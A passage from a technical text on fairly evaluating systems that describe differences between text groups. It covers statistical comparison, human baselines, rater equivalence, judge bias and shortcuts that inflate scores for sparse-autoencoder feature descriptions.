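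The ratio of two systems' improvements over chance is unreliable when their errors are close to chance. If chance is 0.5, errors of 0.49 and 0.48 give a ratio of 2, although the systems differ by one text in a hundred and a small sampling error could reverse their order. Averaging such ratios over many tasks would let a few near-chance tasks dominate the result. It is safer to average each system's improvement over all tasks and then divide.

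The ratio also doesn't show how large the improvements are, since 0.030 and 0.027 give the same 1.11 as 0.30 and 0.27. Evaluators should therefore publish both errors and their difference along with the ratio. If they have a classifier's error, they can include it as an upper bound on the best achievable error. They can also compare both systems with the error of human-written descriptions for the same groups.

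### Keeping the comparison fair

These calculations are useful only if A and B are tested under the same conditions. Both systems should describe the same groups from the same exploration samples and submit the same number of descriptions. The same judge should score all the descriptions on the same held-out samples, with the same settings, since settings can change the scores. Raters should not know which system wrote the output.

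Zhong and colleagues (2022) followed most of this design when they tested which parts of their system mattered. The researchers graded five descriptions from each version of the system for each of 54 tasks, without knowing which version had produced which description. They counted a task as a success if at least one of the five had the same or nearly the same meaning as a human-written description.

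| Version | Successful tasks | Share of 54 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller GPT-3, no fine-tuning, no re-ranking | 4 | 7% |
| With re-ranking by the model judge | 17 | 31% |
| With re-ranking and fine-tuning | 33 | 61% |
| Larger GPT-3, with re-ranking and fine-tuning | 41 | 76% |

Each row makes one change to the row above, so a reader can attribute each gain to that change. With only the first and third rows, a reader couldn't tell how much of the gain came from re-ranking and how much from fine-tuning.

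Blind rating is especially important for qualities that call for personal judgement. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues compared descriptions written with and without the user's goal. They drew two of each kind for each of 100 problems, and three of the researchers rated them without knowing which kind they were. The raters agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.56), but each of them separately favored the descriptions written with the goal, with a p-value below 0.00000001. Had they known the source, that result could have reflected their hopes for their own system. Blinding is imperfect if one system has a recognizable style, though, and raters may well recognize a description that refers to the user's goal.

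### How many pairs and how many tasks

If description A gets 80% of 400 independent pairs right and description B gets 77% of a separate 400 right, their standard errors are √(0.80 × 0.20/400) = 0.02 and 0.021. The standard error of the difference is 0.029, about as large as the difference of 0.03. The ratio of A's accuracy above 50% chance to B's is 0.30/0.27 = 1.11, with a 95% interval from about 0.91 to 1.36, so B could easily be better. Each description would need about 1,440 pairs for a difference of 0.03 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

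Scoring both descriptions on the same pairs reduces the uncertainty, because pairs that are easy or hard for both no longer affect the difference. Suppose both descriptions are right on 70% of pairs, only A's is right on 10%, only B's is right on 7%, and both are wrong on 13%. The standard error of the difference is then

√((0.10 + 0.07 − 0.03²)/400) = 0.021,

and about 720 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 0.03. The more often the two descriptions agree, the greater the saving.

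However, all these pairs come from one task. They can establish that A's description of these two airlines is better than B's, but not that A is the better system. A may be good at describing customer complaints and bad at describing poems. If A's advantage varies between tasks with a standard deviation of τ, the standard error of its average advantage over K tasks with m pairs each is

√((τ² + σ²/m)/K),

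where σ² is the variance of the difference on a single pair, 0.169 in the example above. With τ = 0.08, this gives:

| Tasks | Pairs per task | Pairs in total | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 40,000 | 0.025 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.014 |
| 40 | 400 | 16,000 | 0.013 |

Collecting ten times as many pairs for the same ten tasks barely reduces the standard error. Spreading the original 4,000 pairs over 40 tasks nearly halves it, and an average advantage of 0.03 becomes statistically significant. The evaluator calculates A's error minus B's for each task and estimates the uncertainty from how much those differences vary. The evaluator can also estimate it by resampling whole tasks at random. Einsiedler similarly resamples whole subjects in the lottery data because one person's answers to different lotteries are related.

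Even 54 tasks are few by this standard. The larger GPT-3 succeeded on 41 and the smaller on 33, a gap of 15 percentage points. That gap would be about 1.7 standard errors if the two versions had been tested on separate sets of tasks. They were tested on the same tasks, which probably makes the evidence stronger, but the totals don't show how often only one version succeeded.

The tasks also have to resemble those the system will be used for. Of the 675 problems in the 2023 collection, 278 come from the social sciences and only ten from health. A system could rank first on average on that collection and still be a bad choice for comparing doctors' notes.

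### Reporting the best of five

Scoring each system on the best of five descriptions, as in the 2022 comparison, makes every system look better. If each description has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%. The actual gain is smaller because systems often repeat a description in slightly different words, so their attempts are not independent. But a system allowed five attempts still has a large advantage over one allowed a single attempt.

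Part of the gain in error rate can be luck that disappears on fresh samples. If all five descriptions have a true error of 0.30 and the evaluator measures each on 400 separate pairs, the best will typically appear to have an error of about 0.273, a false gain of 0.027 that is almost as large as A's advantage over B.

When descriptions really differ in quality, taking the best of five reduces error, but it also rewards variety. Suppose one system's descriptions have an average error of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another's have an average of 0.27 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With one description each, the first system is better on average. With the best of five, the second is better, because the expected errors are about 0.24 for the first and 0.21 for the second.

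Both rankings are valid because the better system depends on how its output is used. An analyst who reads five suggestions and checks each may prefer the erratic system, but an automated pipeline that uses a single description needs the consistent one. Einsiedler's score for a typical version of a theory differs in a similar way from the score of its best-fitting version.

The measured error also depends on who chooses the best description. In the 2022 comparison, graders compared each of the five descriptions with the human-written answer and took the highest grade. A user has no such answer and must rely on the system's own ranking or on personal judgement, so the error of the top-ranked description better indicates what the user will get without further checking. The 2022 paper gives results for the top-ranked description in an appendix.

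### Testing many findings at once

Selecting from many findings causes a similar problem for significance tests. If an evaluator runs independent tests on 21 worthless descriptions at the 5% level, there is a 66% chance that at least one will pass.

Zhong and colleagues (2023) faced this problem at two stages. Their system first screened 60 candidates for each group in each of 675 problems, about 81,000 in total, and kept the 3,296 with a p-value below 0.001 according to the model judge. If every candidate had been worthless, only about 81 should have passed by luck on fresh samples. Sampling luck therefore can't account for most of those kept, but systematic mistakes by the model judge could account for many more than 81.

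The researchers then picked 21 of the 3,296 by hand for crowdworkers to check on held-out samples. They chose relevant findings that needed no expert knowledge and were likely to reach significance with fewer than 200 samples. Picking promising findings doesn't invalidate the tests, because the crowdworkers' judgements were new data. But we can't infer much about the other 3,275 from the success rate among the 21.

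To decide which of the 21 to keep, they used the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those kept. They set the limit at 10%. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the 21 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each a cutoff equal to its rank divided by 21, times 0.10.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than its cutoff, and keep that finding and every finding ranked before it.

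The researchers kept 13 findings and described the resulting threshold as 7%. Their published p-values suggest that the standard procedure would keep only 12:

| Rank | Description | p-value | Cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | "uses vivid imagery and metaphors…" | 0.0247 | 0.0524 |
| 12 | "contains keywords related to business…" | 0.0289 | 0.0571 |
| 13 | "mention disasters and crimes…" | 0.0703 | 0.0619 |

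The finding about disasters and crimes has the smallest V of the 13 and misses its cutoff. This hardly affects the overall result because the other 12 pass easily.

A limit of 10% means that about one of the 12 or 13 findings could be false, which is reasonable for suggestions that someone will investigate further. The stricter *Bonferroni correction* limits the chance of even one false finding. At the 5% level, it requires a p-value below 0.05/21 = 0.0024. Seven of the findings meet this threshold, including the one about legroom.

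Five systems form ten pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level makes it fairly likely that two equally good systems will appear to differ. Zhong and colleagues (2022) reduced this risk by predicting the order of their five versions and testing only the four comparisons their predictions concerned.

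## Adding human performance as a reference point

An error of 0.20 is easier to interpret if the reader knows the human baseline, which is the error of people's own descriptions of the same groups. A system's error of 0.42 on the two airlines would look poor if people's descriptions averaged 0.35, but good if they averaged 0.45. This comparison doesn't require knowing the best achievable error.

In these evaluations, people write descriptions, judge whether a description holds for a sample, and rate how good an output is. Only the human-written descriptions give a baseline for a system that writes descriptions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), an example of rating, experts reviewed research proposals by language models alongside papers that researchers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The models' proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected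 success. Such ratings can cover qualities that a sorting test ignores, but they are expert opinions and can't be converted into an error rate.

### One expert and ten clusters

Zhong and colleagues (2022) compared their system with an expert, one of the researchers, on ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences. For each cluster, the expert read 20 samples and wrote a description, then picked what he considered the best of the system's five highest-ranked descriptions. Crowdworkers used both descriptions to judge pairs of sentences, one from the cluster and one from outside it. Average accuracy over the ten clusters was 0.80 with the system's descriptions and 0.77 with the expert's, or error rates of 0.20 and 0.23. The researchers concluded that the system was at least on par with the expert most of the time.

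Parts of this design are good. Crowdworkers judged both sets of descriptions, so neither side gained from a lenient judge. The expert also wrote his descriptions before he saw the system's, so he couldn't borrow from them.

Ten clusters may be too few to establish the difference of 0.03 between system and expert, and the paper gives no standard error for it. If the difference varied from cluster to cluster with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the mean difference would be 0.10/√10 ≈ 0.03, as large as the difference itself, and the 95% interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.10. It would then take about 43 clusters for a difference of 0.03 to reach significance, and about 87 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 0.10 is my assumption, and if the standard deviation were only 0.03, ten clusters would be enough.

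More clusters wouldn't solve the problem of having only one expert. Suppose experts differ in their average accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.03. A different expert could then easily have matched the system, or fallen twice as far behind it. Averaging over nine experts would reduce this uncertainty to 0.01.

The system also read far more than the expert, who read 20 of the roughly 156 sentences in an average cluster. The system showed GPT-3 five sentences from each group at a time, in 30 selections, and checked every candidate description on 400 pairs. Twenty sentences are often too few to choose between two good descriptions. If one description is true of 60% of a cluster and the other of 50%, and the two are unrelated, the weaker one will fit more of the 20 sentences about one time in five. A system that checks every sentence avoids this mistake, but the model judging the sentences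 can make others.

The system was also better able to optimize for the score, because it ranked its candidates by an estimate of the same accuracy that the crowdworkers later measured. The expert received no such feedback and may have written the description that made the most sense of the cluster instead of the one that gave the most accurate sorting.

Because the expert chose among five descriptions, the 0.80 measures a system and a person working together. On the same paper's main benchmark, the best system came close to the human-written answer on 32 of 54 tasks when only its top-ranked description counted, on 40 with two descriptions, and on 41 with five. Those graders always credited the best of the five, whereas the expert had only his reading of 20 sentences to go by and may sometimes have passed over the most accurate description.

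The experiment therefore supports the claim that a system built on GPT-3, with a person choosing among its suggestions, described these clusters about as well as one researcher did after a short reading. The experiment can't establish that the system was better than experts, or even than this researcher.

### Five samples for each side

An appendix to the 2023 paper describes a comparison in which people and the model read more similar amounts of text. Zhong and colleagues (2023) wanted people to write hypotheses that could serve as training data. In their interface, an annotator saw five texts from each of two groups, wrote one or more descriptions of the difference, and marked which texts satisfied each description.

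The researchers considered this hard even with ten texts, so they helped the annotators by choosing texts typical of each group and highlighting the words that most influenced a classifier trained to tell the groups apart.

In a first trial on Wikipedia clusters, the researchers acted as annotators and wrote two to four valid hypotheses for each pair of groups, while GPT-3 produced four to six. About a third of the valid hypotheses were variations of others. If most of these repeats were GPT-3's, its lead in distinct ideas was smaller than its lead in total hypotheses. In about a third of cases, the researchers found something GPT-3 had missed, while GPT-3 found something new in nearly every case. The researchers concluded that human-written examples would not help them train a better system and dropped the plan to use them.

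They call these results preliminary, and the trial did not measure error, since a hypothesis that is valid for ten texts may fail on the next hundred. A property that is true of half the texts in both groups doesn't distinguish them, but it will hold for all five target texts and none of the five comparison texts with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. That is rare for any one property, but an imaginative writer can think of hundreds, and most readers would accept an imperfect separation, which is more likely to happen by chance. A system that lists more hypotheses has more chances to include such accidents. Scoring every hypothesis on held-out texts would have shown which side's hypotheses held beyond the original ten.

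The overlap is more informative than the counts. Each side found differences that the other missed, so an analyst would probably have done better with both lists than with either alone, which can't be seen by comparing average errors.

### Designing a fair baseline

Published human baselines often omit information readers need to interpret them. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and models, although claims of "super-human" performance often rest on them. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. Of these, 49 report a human baseline and 47 give a score for it, but only one reports how much time people had.

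The first decision is whom to recruit. The researchers who built the system are a poor choice because they know what its outputs look like and want it to do well. A fair comparison for airline reviews might use market analysts, because they would otherwise do the work, while one for doctors' notes needs doctors. Crowdworkers are cheaper, but beating them shows only that the system is better than people with no experience of the task.

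*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with experts at choosing and interpreting experiments, has one of the more careful recent designs. The researchers recruited 24 people with experience directly related to their tasks and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting. At least two experts then attempted each task, with the same time limit, computing budget and coding assistant as the AI systems. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

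People and systems read differently, so there is more than one way to give them equal resources. An evaluator can give both the same 20 texts to test which draws the better conclusion from the same evidence. To test which is more useful to an employer, the evaluator can give both two hours, though the system will read thousands of texts in that time. Both comparisons are legitimate. If resources allow, the evaluator should also have people write descriptions after 5, 20 and 100 texts. If their error is still falling at 100, the baseline mostly reflects how long they were willing to read.

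Tools raise a similar issue. An analyst with a computer can count words across every text in seconds to find which are more common in one group, so forbidding such tools makes the human baseline weaker than ordinary practice. Language models are a harder case, because a person who asks one for ideas no longer provides a human baseline. Banning language models may not be enough with crowdworkers, since the 2023 paper cites research that found crowdworkers widely using them for writing tasks.

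The writers should also know how the evaluator will score them. Someone asked to "describe this group" might write "mostly complaints, with some praise for the crew", which a judge can't apply to a single review. Writers need the same rules as the system, a few practice groups with feedback, and an incentive to try. A bonus for low error on held-back samples rewards what a system optimizes when it ranks its candidates by estimated accuracy.

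Finally, the evaluator has to decide which human score to report. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt at each task, which sets a higher bar than the average. The gap depends on how much people's scores vary. Suppose writers' errors on a task are normally distributed with a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.04.

| Writers | Expected error of the best description |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.230 |
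| 2 | 0.207 |
| 3 | 0.196 |
| 5 | 0.183 |
| 10 | 0.168 |

A system with an error of 0.20 beats the average writer and, on average, the best of two writers, but loses to the best of three. Whether the system is "better than people" therefore depends on how many people the evaluator hired. These figures assume that the evaluator knows each description's true error. An evaluator who picks the best human description and reports its error from the samples used to pick it will make people look better than they are, just as reporting a system's best of five this way makes the system look better than it is.

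*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, lists details that a report should also include here: the number of participants, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, what resources they had, and any difference between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. For hypothesis generation, it should also give the number of texts each person read and the number of descriptions each submitted, and include the descriptions. Other researchers can then compare new systems with the same human descriptions, if they rescore everything with one judge.

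### How many people a system is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, propose a measure called *rater equivalence*, which avoids the choice between average and best human performance as the reference point. They studied classifiers, such as a model that decides whether a comment breaks a website's rules. A classifier's rater equivalence is the smallest number of people whose combined judgement scores as well as the classifier when both are scored against other people's labels.

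To calculate how many human raters a classifier is equivalent to, the evaluator needs several human labels for each item. Some of them serve as the answer key. The evaluator combines the others into simulated panels of one, two, three or more people, scores each panel size, and plots the scores as a *power curve*. The classifier is equivalent to the panel size at which the curve matches its score. In one illustration, a classifier is equivalent to 1.96 raters, meaning that it matches a panel with two people for 96% of items and one person for the rest.

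The measure suits a model that judges samples. Suppose that for every review, 80% of people would give one answer about legroom and 20% the other. Two people then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of reviews. The majority of three people agrees with another person on 73.8%, and the majority of five on 76.5%. Adding a second or fourth person doesn't help, because ties require a coin toss. A model judge that agrees with a random person on 73% of reviews is equivalent to about 2.9 raters, and one that agrees on 76% is equivalent to about 4.8. A gain of only three percentage points is therefore equivalent to adding about two raters per review.

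If the evaluator combines the human answers poorly, the panels score badly and the classifier appears to be worth more people than it is. Resnick and colleagues therefore use a method based on Bayes' rule, which accounts for how common each pattern of answers is in the data. They also warn that estimates from few items tend to be too high.

When people have legitimate differences of opinion about the right label, Resnick and colleagues advise scoring a classifier against one person at a time and averaging the results, instead of the common practice of scoring it against a majority vote. Suppose 60% of people consider each text in a set offensive. A model that always answers "offensive" agrees with a random person 60% of the time, but with the majority vote of a large panel nearly 100% of the time. The 60% figure is the better measure of how many people the model satisfies. Resnick and colleagues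 prove that averaging over individuals gives the right expected value in such cases, while a majority vote can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Where there is a fact of the matter, such as whether a message contains a link, the evaluator should use gold labels. If these are unavailable and every mistake is equally harmful, no panel size is guaranteed to rank two classifiers correctly.

The same idea can be adapted to writing descriptions. The evaluator asks several people to describe the same groups, uses one set of samples to select the best description from each simulated panel, and measures that description's error on another set. With the figures in the table, a system with an error of 0.20 is worth about 2.7 writers if the selection makes no mistakes. Selection takes the place of the combining method. If the evaluator instead picked a description from the panel at random, the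 panel's expected error would stay at 0.23 regardless of its size, and the system would seem to be worth more than any number of writers.

### Is agreement between people an upper limit?

A system can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between people is not the highest score a system can reach, though evaluators sometimes treat it that way. In the legroom example, two people agree on 68% of reviews, while a judge that always gives the more popular answer agrees with a random person on 80%.

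More generally, let *s* be the share of people who give the more popular answer about an item. Two random people agree with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)², and the best possible judge agrees with a random person with probability *s*. The second probability is larger unless people are unanimous or evenly split. A judge's agreement with people is therefore limited by the average of *s* across items, which is usually higher than the agreement between two people.

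This limit applies only when people's answers are the answer key. In the sorting test, the key is the record of which airline or cluster each text came from, so human disagreement limits a description's accuracy only indirectly, when people are the judges. A perfect description has a V of 1, but if the judge has the same error rates in both groups, the measured V falls to J. If crowdworkers are wrong on 13% of both true and false cases, J is 0.74 and even a perfect description will have a measured error of 0.13. The same limit applies to human-written and system-written descriptions.

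### When experts' preferences are the answer key

Some hypotheses have no groups to sort. Funders, for example, have to decide whether to support a research proposal before anyone knows how it will turn out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which proposals experienced researchers prefer in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. No one had carried out the proposals, so the study used agreement with experts as a substitute for ground truth.

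Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They first scored independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal to another written for the same prompt, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one researcher had strong confidence and scored the proposals at least two points apart, and they let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs.

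They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. For many pairs, no researcher outside the discussion had scored both proposals, so they drew each proposal's score at random from those given by researchers who had not discussed it with the person who supplied the label. On the 50 pairs for which one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Because the pairs were filtered, both figures are estimates for relatively clear choices, and experts would agree much less often on a typical pair of proposals.

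If the raters are interchangeable, a model that always predicted the experts' majority preference would score between 77% and 87% against these labels. It would score 87% if the majority were equally large on every pair, and 77% if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

The best model in August 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. The others scored as low as 41%, and all were within two standard errors of chance. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so their ranking is uncertain.

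The models scored low partly because they gave the prompts too much weight, even though they and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals shared a prompt. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and experts therefore comes from a specific bias that better instructions or training might correct.

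A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither side in *TASTE* had enough time to form a considered opinion. Researchers had 90 minutes to score about 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. More effort helped Fable 5, which rose from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest. More time would probably have helped the experts too, since 17% of the disagreements in transcripts of their discussions arose because someone had misread a proposal. But extra reading time wouldn't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about what would work in practice, or the 21% that came from different views of what matters in research.

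The low scores show that these models can't yet predict this group of experts' preferences, but not whether the experts or the models are right about which research would succeed. *TASTE* is a reason to keep having people rate the quality of hypotheses, even where models are good enough to judge whether a review mentions legroom.

### Why "human level" can be a low bar

Human performance isn't an upper limit. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that test how efficiently a player works out unfamiliar rules. At its launch, according to R&D World, people could solve every game and no leading AI model scored above 1%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, says it had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even once AI could finish the games. Instead, Astra, a 2026 model, matched and then surpassed the human baseline for number of actions. In one run,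 it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, with an average reduction of about half.

We should expect that a system can beat people at describing large groups of text, because people read slowly. Suppose 5% of one airline's reviews contain complaints about lost luggage, compared with 1% of another's. Someone who reads 20 of the first airline's reviews has a 36% chance of seeing no such complaint, while a system that reads 8,500 will find about 425. If the system finds the difference and the person doesn't, the reason may be that the system read more reviews, not that it reasoned better.

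A system can match people and still leave much of the difference between two groups unexplained. If people's descriptions have an error of 0.23, the best possible description has an error of 0.12, and chance is 0.5, a system that matches people achieves (0.5 − 0.23)/(0.5 − 0.12) = 71% of the possible improvement over chance. For some pairs of groups, people's descriptions may do no better than chance. A system that matches them on those tasks has found nothing, so counting the tasks as successes overstates the system's performance. Evaluators should therefore publish the human error for each task, along with chance and any estimate of the best achievable error. They can compare the system with people using the ratio of improvements over chance, just as they would compare two systems.

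### Judges that favour model-written descriptions

Crowdworkers judged both the human and the system descriptions in the 2022 cluster experiment. A language model judge might have favoured the system, because language models wrote its descriptions. In a test of quality, such a preference would raise the system's ratings directly. The sorting test partly protects against this, because V stays the same if the judge is readier to say "yes" to model-written phrases and accepts 10 percentage points more samples in both groups.

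The protection fails if the judge applies model-written descriptions more accurately than human-written ones. Suppose a person's description and a system's description would each have an accuracy of 0.77 with a perfect judge, so V is 0.54 for both. If J is 0.75 for the system's description and 0.65 for the person's, the system's measured accuracy is 0.70 and the person's is 0.68. This false advantage, 0.027 before rounding, is almost as large as the published difference between the 2022 system and the expert.

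The way researchers train judges could produce such a gap. Zhong and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the model that wrote descriptions and the model that judged them on the same 302 hypotheses, and they noticed that the first model sometimes repeated hypotheses from that set. In 2023, they fine-tuned the judge on descriptions that their own system had written. Both judges were trained on phrases like the system's, so a person who used other words would have been at a disadvantage.

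There is little direct evidence of this bias in sorting tests. The 2023 experiment in which a model learned from its own scores is consistent with the bias, but it included no human-written descriptions, so we can't use it to distinguish a preference for the model's own phrasing from the judge's other mistakes.

An evaluator can test for the bias by having people and the model judge the same mixture of human-written and system-written descriptions. These accuracies are invented:

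| Judge | System's descriptions | People's descriptions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Language model | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

If the model judge made more mistakes than the crowdworkers, but equally often on both kinds of description, the difference between system and people would shrink. Instead, it grows from 0.03 to 0.07, which suggests that the judge is biased towards the system. To look for the cause, the evaluator can have someone reword all the descriptions in the same style without changing their meaning. If the difference falls back to about 0.03, the wording caused the increase.

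## Checking that the score depends on the description

A description can get a good score for reasons unrelated to its content. Suppose a model judge wrongly answers "yes" for 15% of long reviews but only 5% of short ones, because long reviews contain more text that it can mistake for a match. Suppose also that 80% of the target reviews are long, compared with 40% of the comparison reviews. If a description is true of no review, the judge will still accept it for 13% of the target group and 9% of the comparison group. V is then 0.04, higher than for the weakest of the 13 discoveries Zhong and colleagues published in 2023.

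An evaluator can catch this with two kinds of control. One is a *shuffled description*, which was written for a different pair of groups but is scored on these reviews. If it were false of every review, it would also get about 0.04, so the original description would do no better than an unrelated one. The other is a rule that ignores the description, such as answering "yes" to every long review. That rule has a V of 0.40, higher than any of the 13 discoveries.

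A difference in length is at least a real property of the reviews. The problem is worse when the evaluator's software introduces a difference while preparing the test, as has happened in tests of descriptions of units inside language models.

### Features and their scores

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token at each layer by a long list of numbers. Single numbers in the list often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list *x* as a weighted sum,

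x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each *d* is a fixed direction and each *z* is a weight. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, training makes the sum as close to *x* as possible while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. Their autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-2B turns 2,304 numbers into 73,728 weights, of which at most a few hundred are active at once. Researchers call each direction and its weight a *feature*, and the weight on a given token is the feature's *activation*. A set of features is a *dictionary*.

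The 73,728 features are too many to describe by hand, so one language model (the *explainer*) reads texts on which a feature is highly active and writes a description. Another model acts as the judge. There are three common tests.

In *simulation*, the judge reads the description and a passage and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predictions *p* and the actual activations *a*, taken over all tokens in all test passages:

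r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²).

The crowdsourced neuron study used the same kind of correlation for units that respond to pictures.

In *detection*, the judge sees passages on which the feature is active (positive items) and others on which it is not (negative items), and decides which ones fit the description. *Fuzzing* marks some of the tokens, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit. In positive items, the marked tokens activate the feature, so a good fuzzing score requires a description that identifies the right words as well as the right passages.

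Detection and fuzzing scores are often *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of positive items accepted and the share of negative items rejected. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + V)/2, and subtracting it from 1 gives the error, so a score of 0.838 is an error of 0.162. If 20 of 25 items are positive, a judge that always answers "yes" is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

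### Marks that give away the answer

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for rules that do well on these tests without using the description. Chen used the results of 1,001 past fuzzing runs on 500 random features of GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. The results are stored on Neuronpedia, a public website about features. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B were the judges in all but one run. A typical run has 20 positive and five negative items, each 17 tokens long.

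The software marks the two kinds of item differently. In a positive item, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that item. For the negative items, it takes the average number of tokens with any activation per positive item, rounds it up to a whole number *n*, and marks *n* tokens in each negative item. Weakly active tokens count towards *n* but get no marks in the positive items. The negative items therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. In one run, every negative item had two marks and every positive item had one.

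Chen's count rule answers "no" if an item has exactly *n* marks and "yes" otherwise. The table compares its balanced accuracy with that of the language-model judges and two other rules.

| Judge or rule | First 500 features | 500 new features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language models, with the description | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Count rule, given *n* | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| "Yes" if the item has fewer marks than the run's maximum | 0.905 | 0.902 |
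| "Yes" if the marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.913 |

The comparison with the count rule is not quite fair, because Chen gave the rule *n*, which the software calculates from the activations and a judge never sees. The last two rules don't need *n*. Chen found them after seeing the first results, so their scores on the first 500 features could be partly luck. But Chen then preregistered both rules before testing them on 500 new features, and they did almost as well. The last rule needs only the marks in a single item, so any judge could apply it.

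The result may not hold for other models. On 27 runs for 12 features of Gemma-2-2B, the count rule scored 0.981 and the stored judges scored 0.794. Without *n*, the maximum rule scored 0.837, but the interval for its difference from the judges, −0.13 to 0.17, includes zero. The unbroken-span rule scored 0.730, less than the judges.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's published code. That code shuffles the items in an order that depends on *n* and the random seed, and this order matched the stored order in all 2,030 runs that Chen checked. This is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are right.

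The judges did not necessarily use the count rule, even though it works on the original items. Chen gave the negative items marks with the same pattern as those in positive items, which reduced the count rule's score to 0.499. Llama 3.1 70B, which had scored 0.861 on the original items in Chen's rerun, was evidently not counting marks, since its score changed by only 0.001.

There is some evidence that Gemini used another shortcut. The middle token of a positive item nearly always has a mark, and Gemini accepted positive items 24 percentage points less often when that token was unmarked. For Llama the difference was four points and could be due to chance. The items with and without a marked middle token were different, though, and those without may be harder to judge.

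### Predicting activations without the description

Simulation scores can also be high without the description. Neuronpedia cuts its 17-token passages around the point of highest activation, so 91% of the activating passages peak on the ninth token, the middle one. A rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gets an average correlation of 0.732. Chen's main judge for simulation was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. With the real descriptions, Jev got only 0.478 on 49 features with passages of this kind.

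Chen also trained a small network to predict which tokens in such passages activate a feature. It scored 0.526 when trained with the descriptions and 0.438 without them. Because the network could reach 83% of the first score from the passages alone, that score by itself doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed.

The test sets that OpenAI released in 2023 allow a different shortcut, because they mix each neuron's most activating passages with random ones. Across 400 neurons, predicting each passage's true average activation for every token in it would give an average correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's token-by-token predictions. A judge couldn't do this, because it doesn't have the true activations, but 0.288 is the most it could score on average by recognizing the right passages without knowing which words matter.

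Chen separates the two skills with the formula

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation between predicted and actual activations within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the predicted and actual passage averages. η² is the share of the variation in actual activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Predictions that are constant within each passage have η̂ = 1, so the first term vanishes and their score can't exceed η. A good description should help a judge recognize the right passages, so the second term legitimately contributes to the score, but a reader needs the first term to know whether the description identifies the right words.

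To remove the position shortcut, Chen cut new 64-token passages from ordinary web text. For each of 49 features, about five passages had the feature's peak at a random position and five were random text.

| Source of the predictions | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Jev, real description | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled description | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real description | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled description | 0.019 |
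| Middle token only | 0.003 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
| Each passage's true average | 0.166 |

Most of Jev's score, 0.285 of 0.331, comes from the term for differences within passages. Both models clearly used the description. Llama's result matters more for other researchers because its weights are public.

When Chen varied passage length and position separately, short passages raised Jev's score by 0.084, and centring them made almost no difference. Jev's fall from 0.478 to 0.331 therefore doesn't seem to show that it had been relying on the middle position.

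### A test with two conditions

Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if

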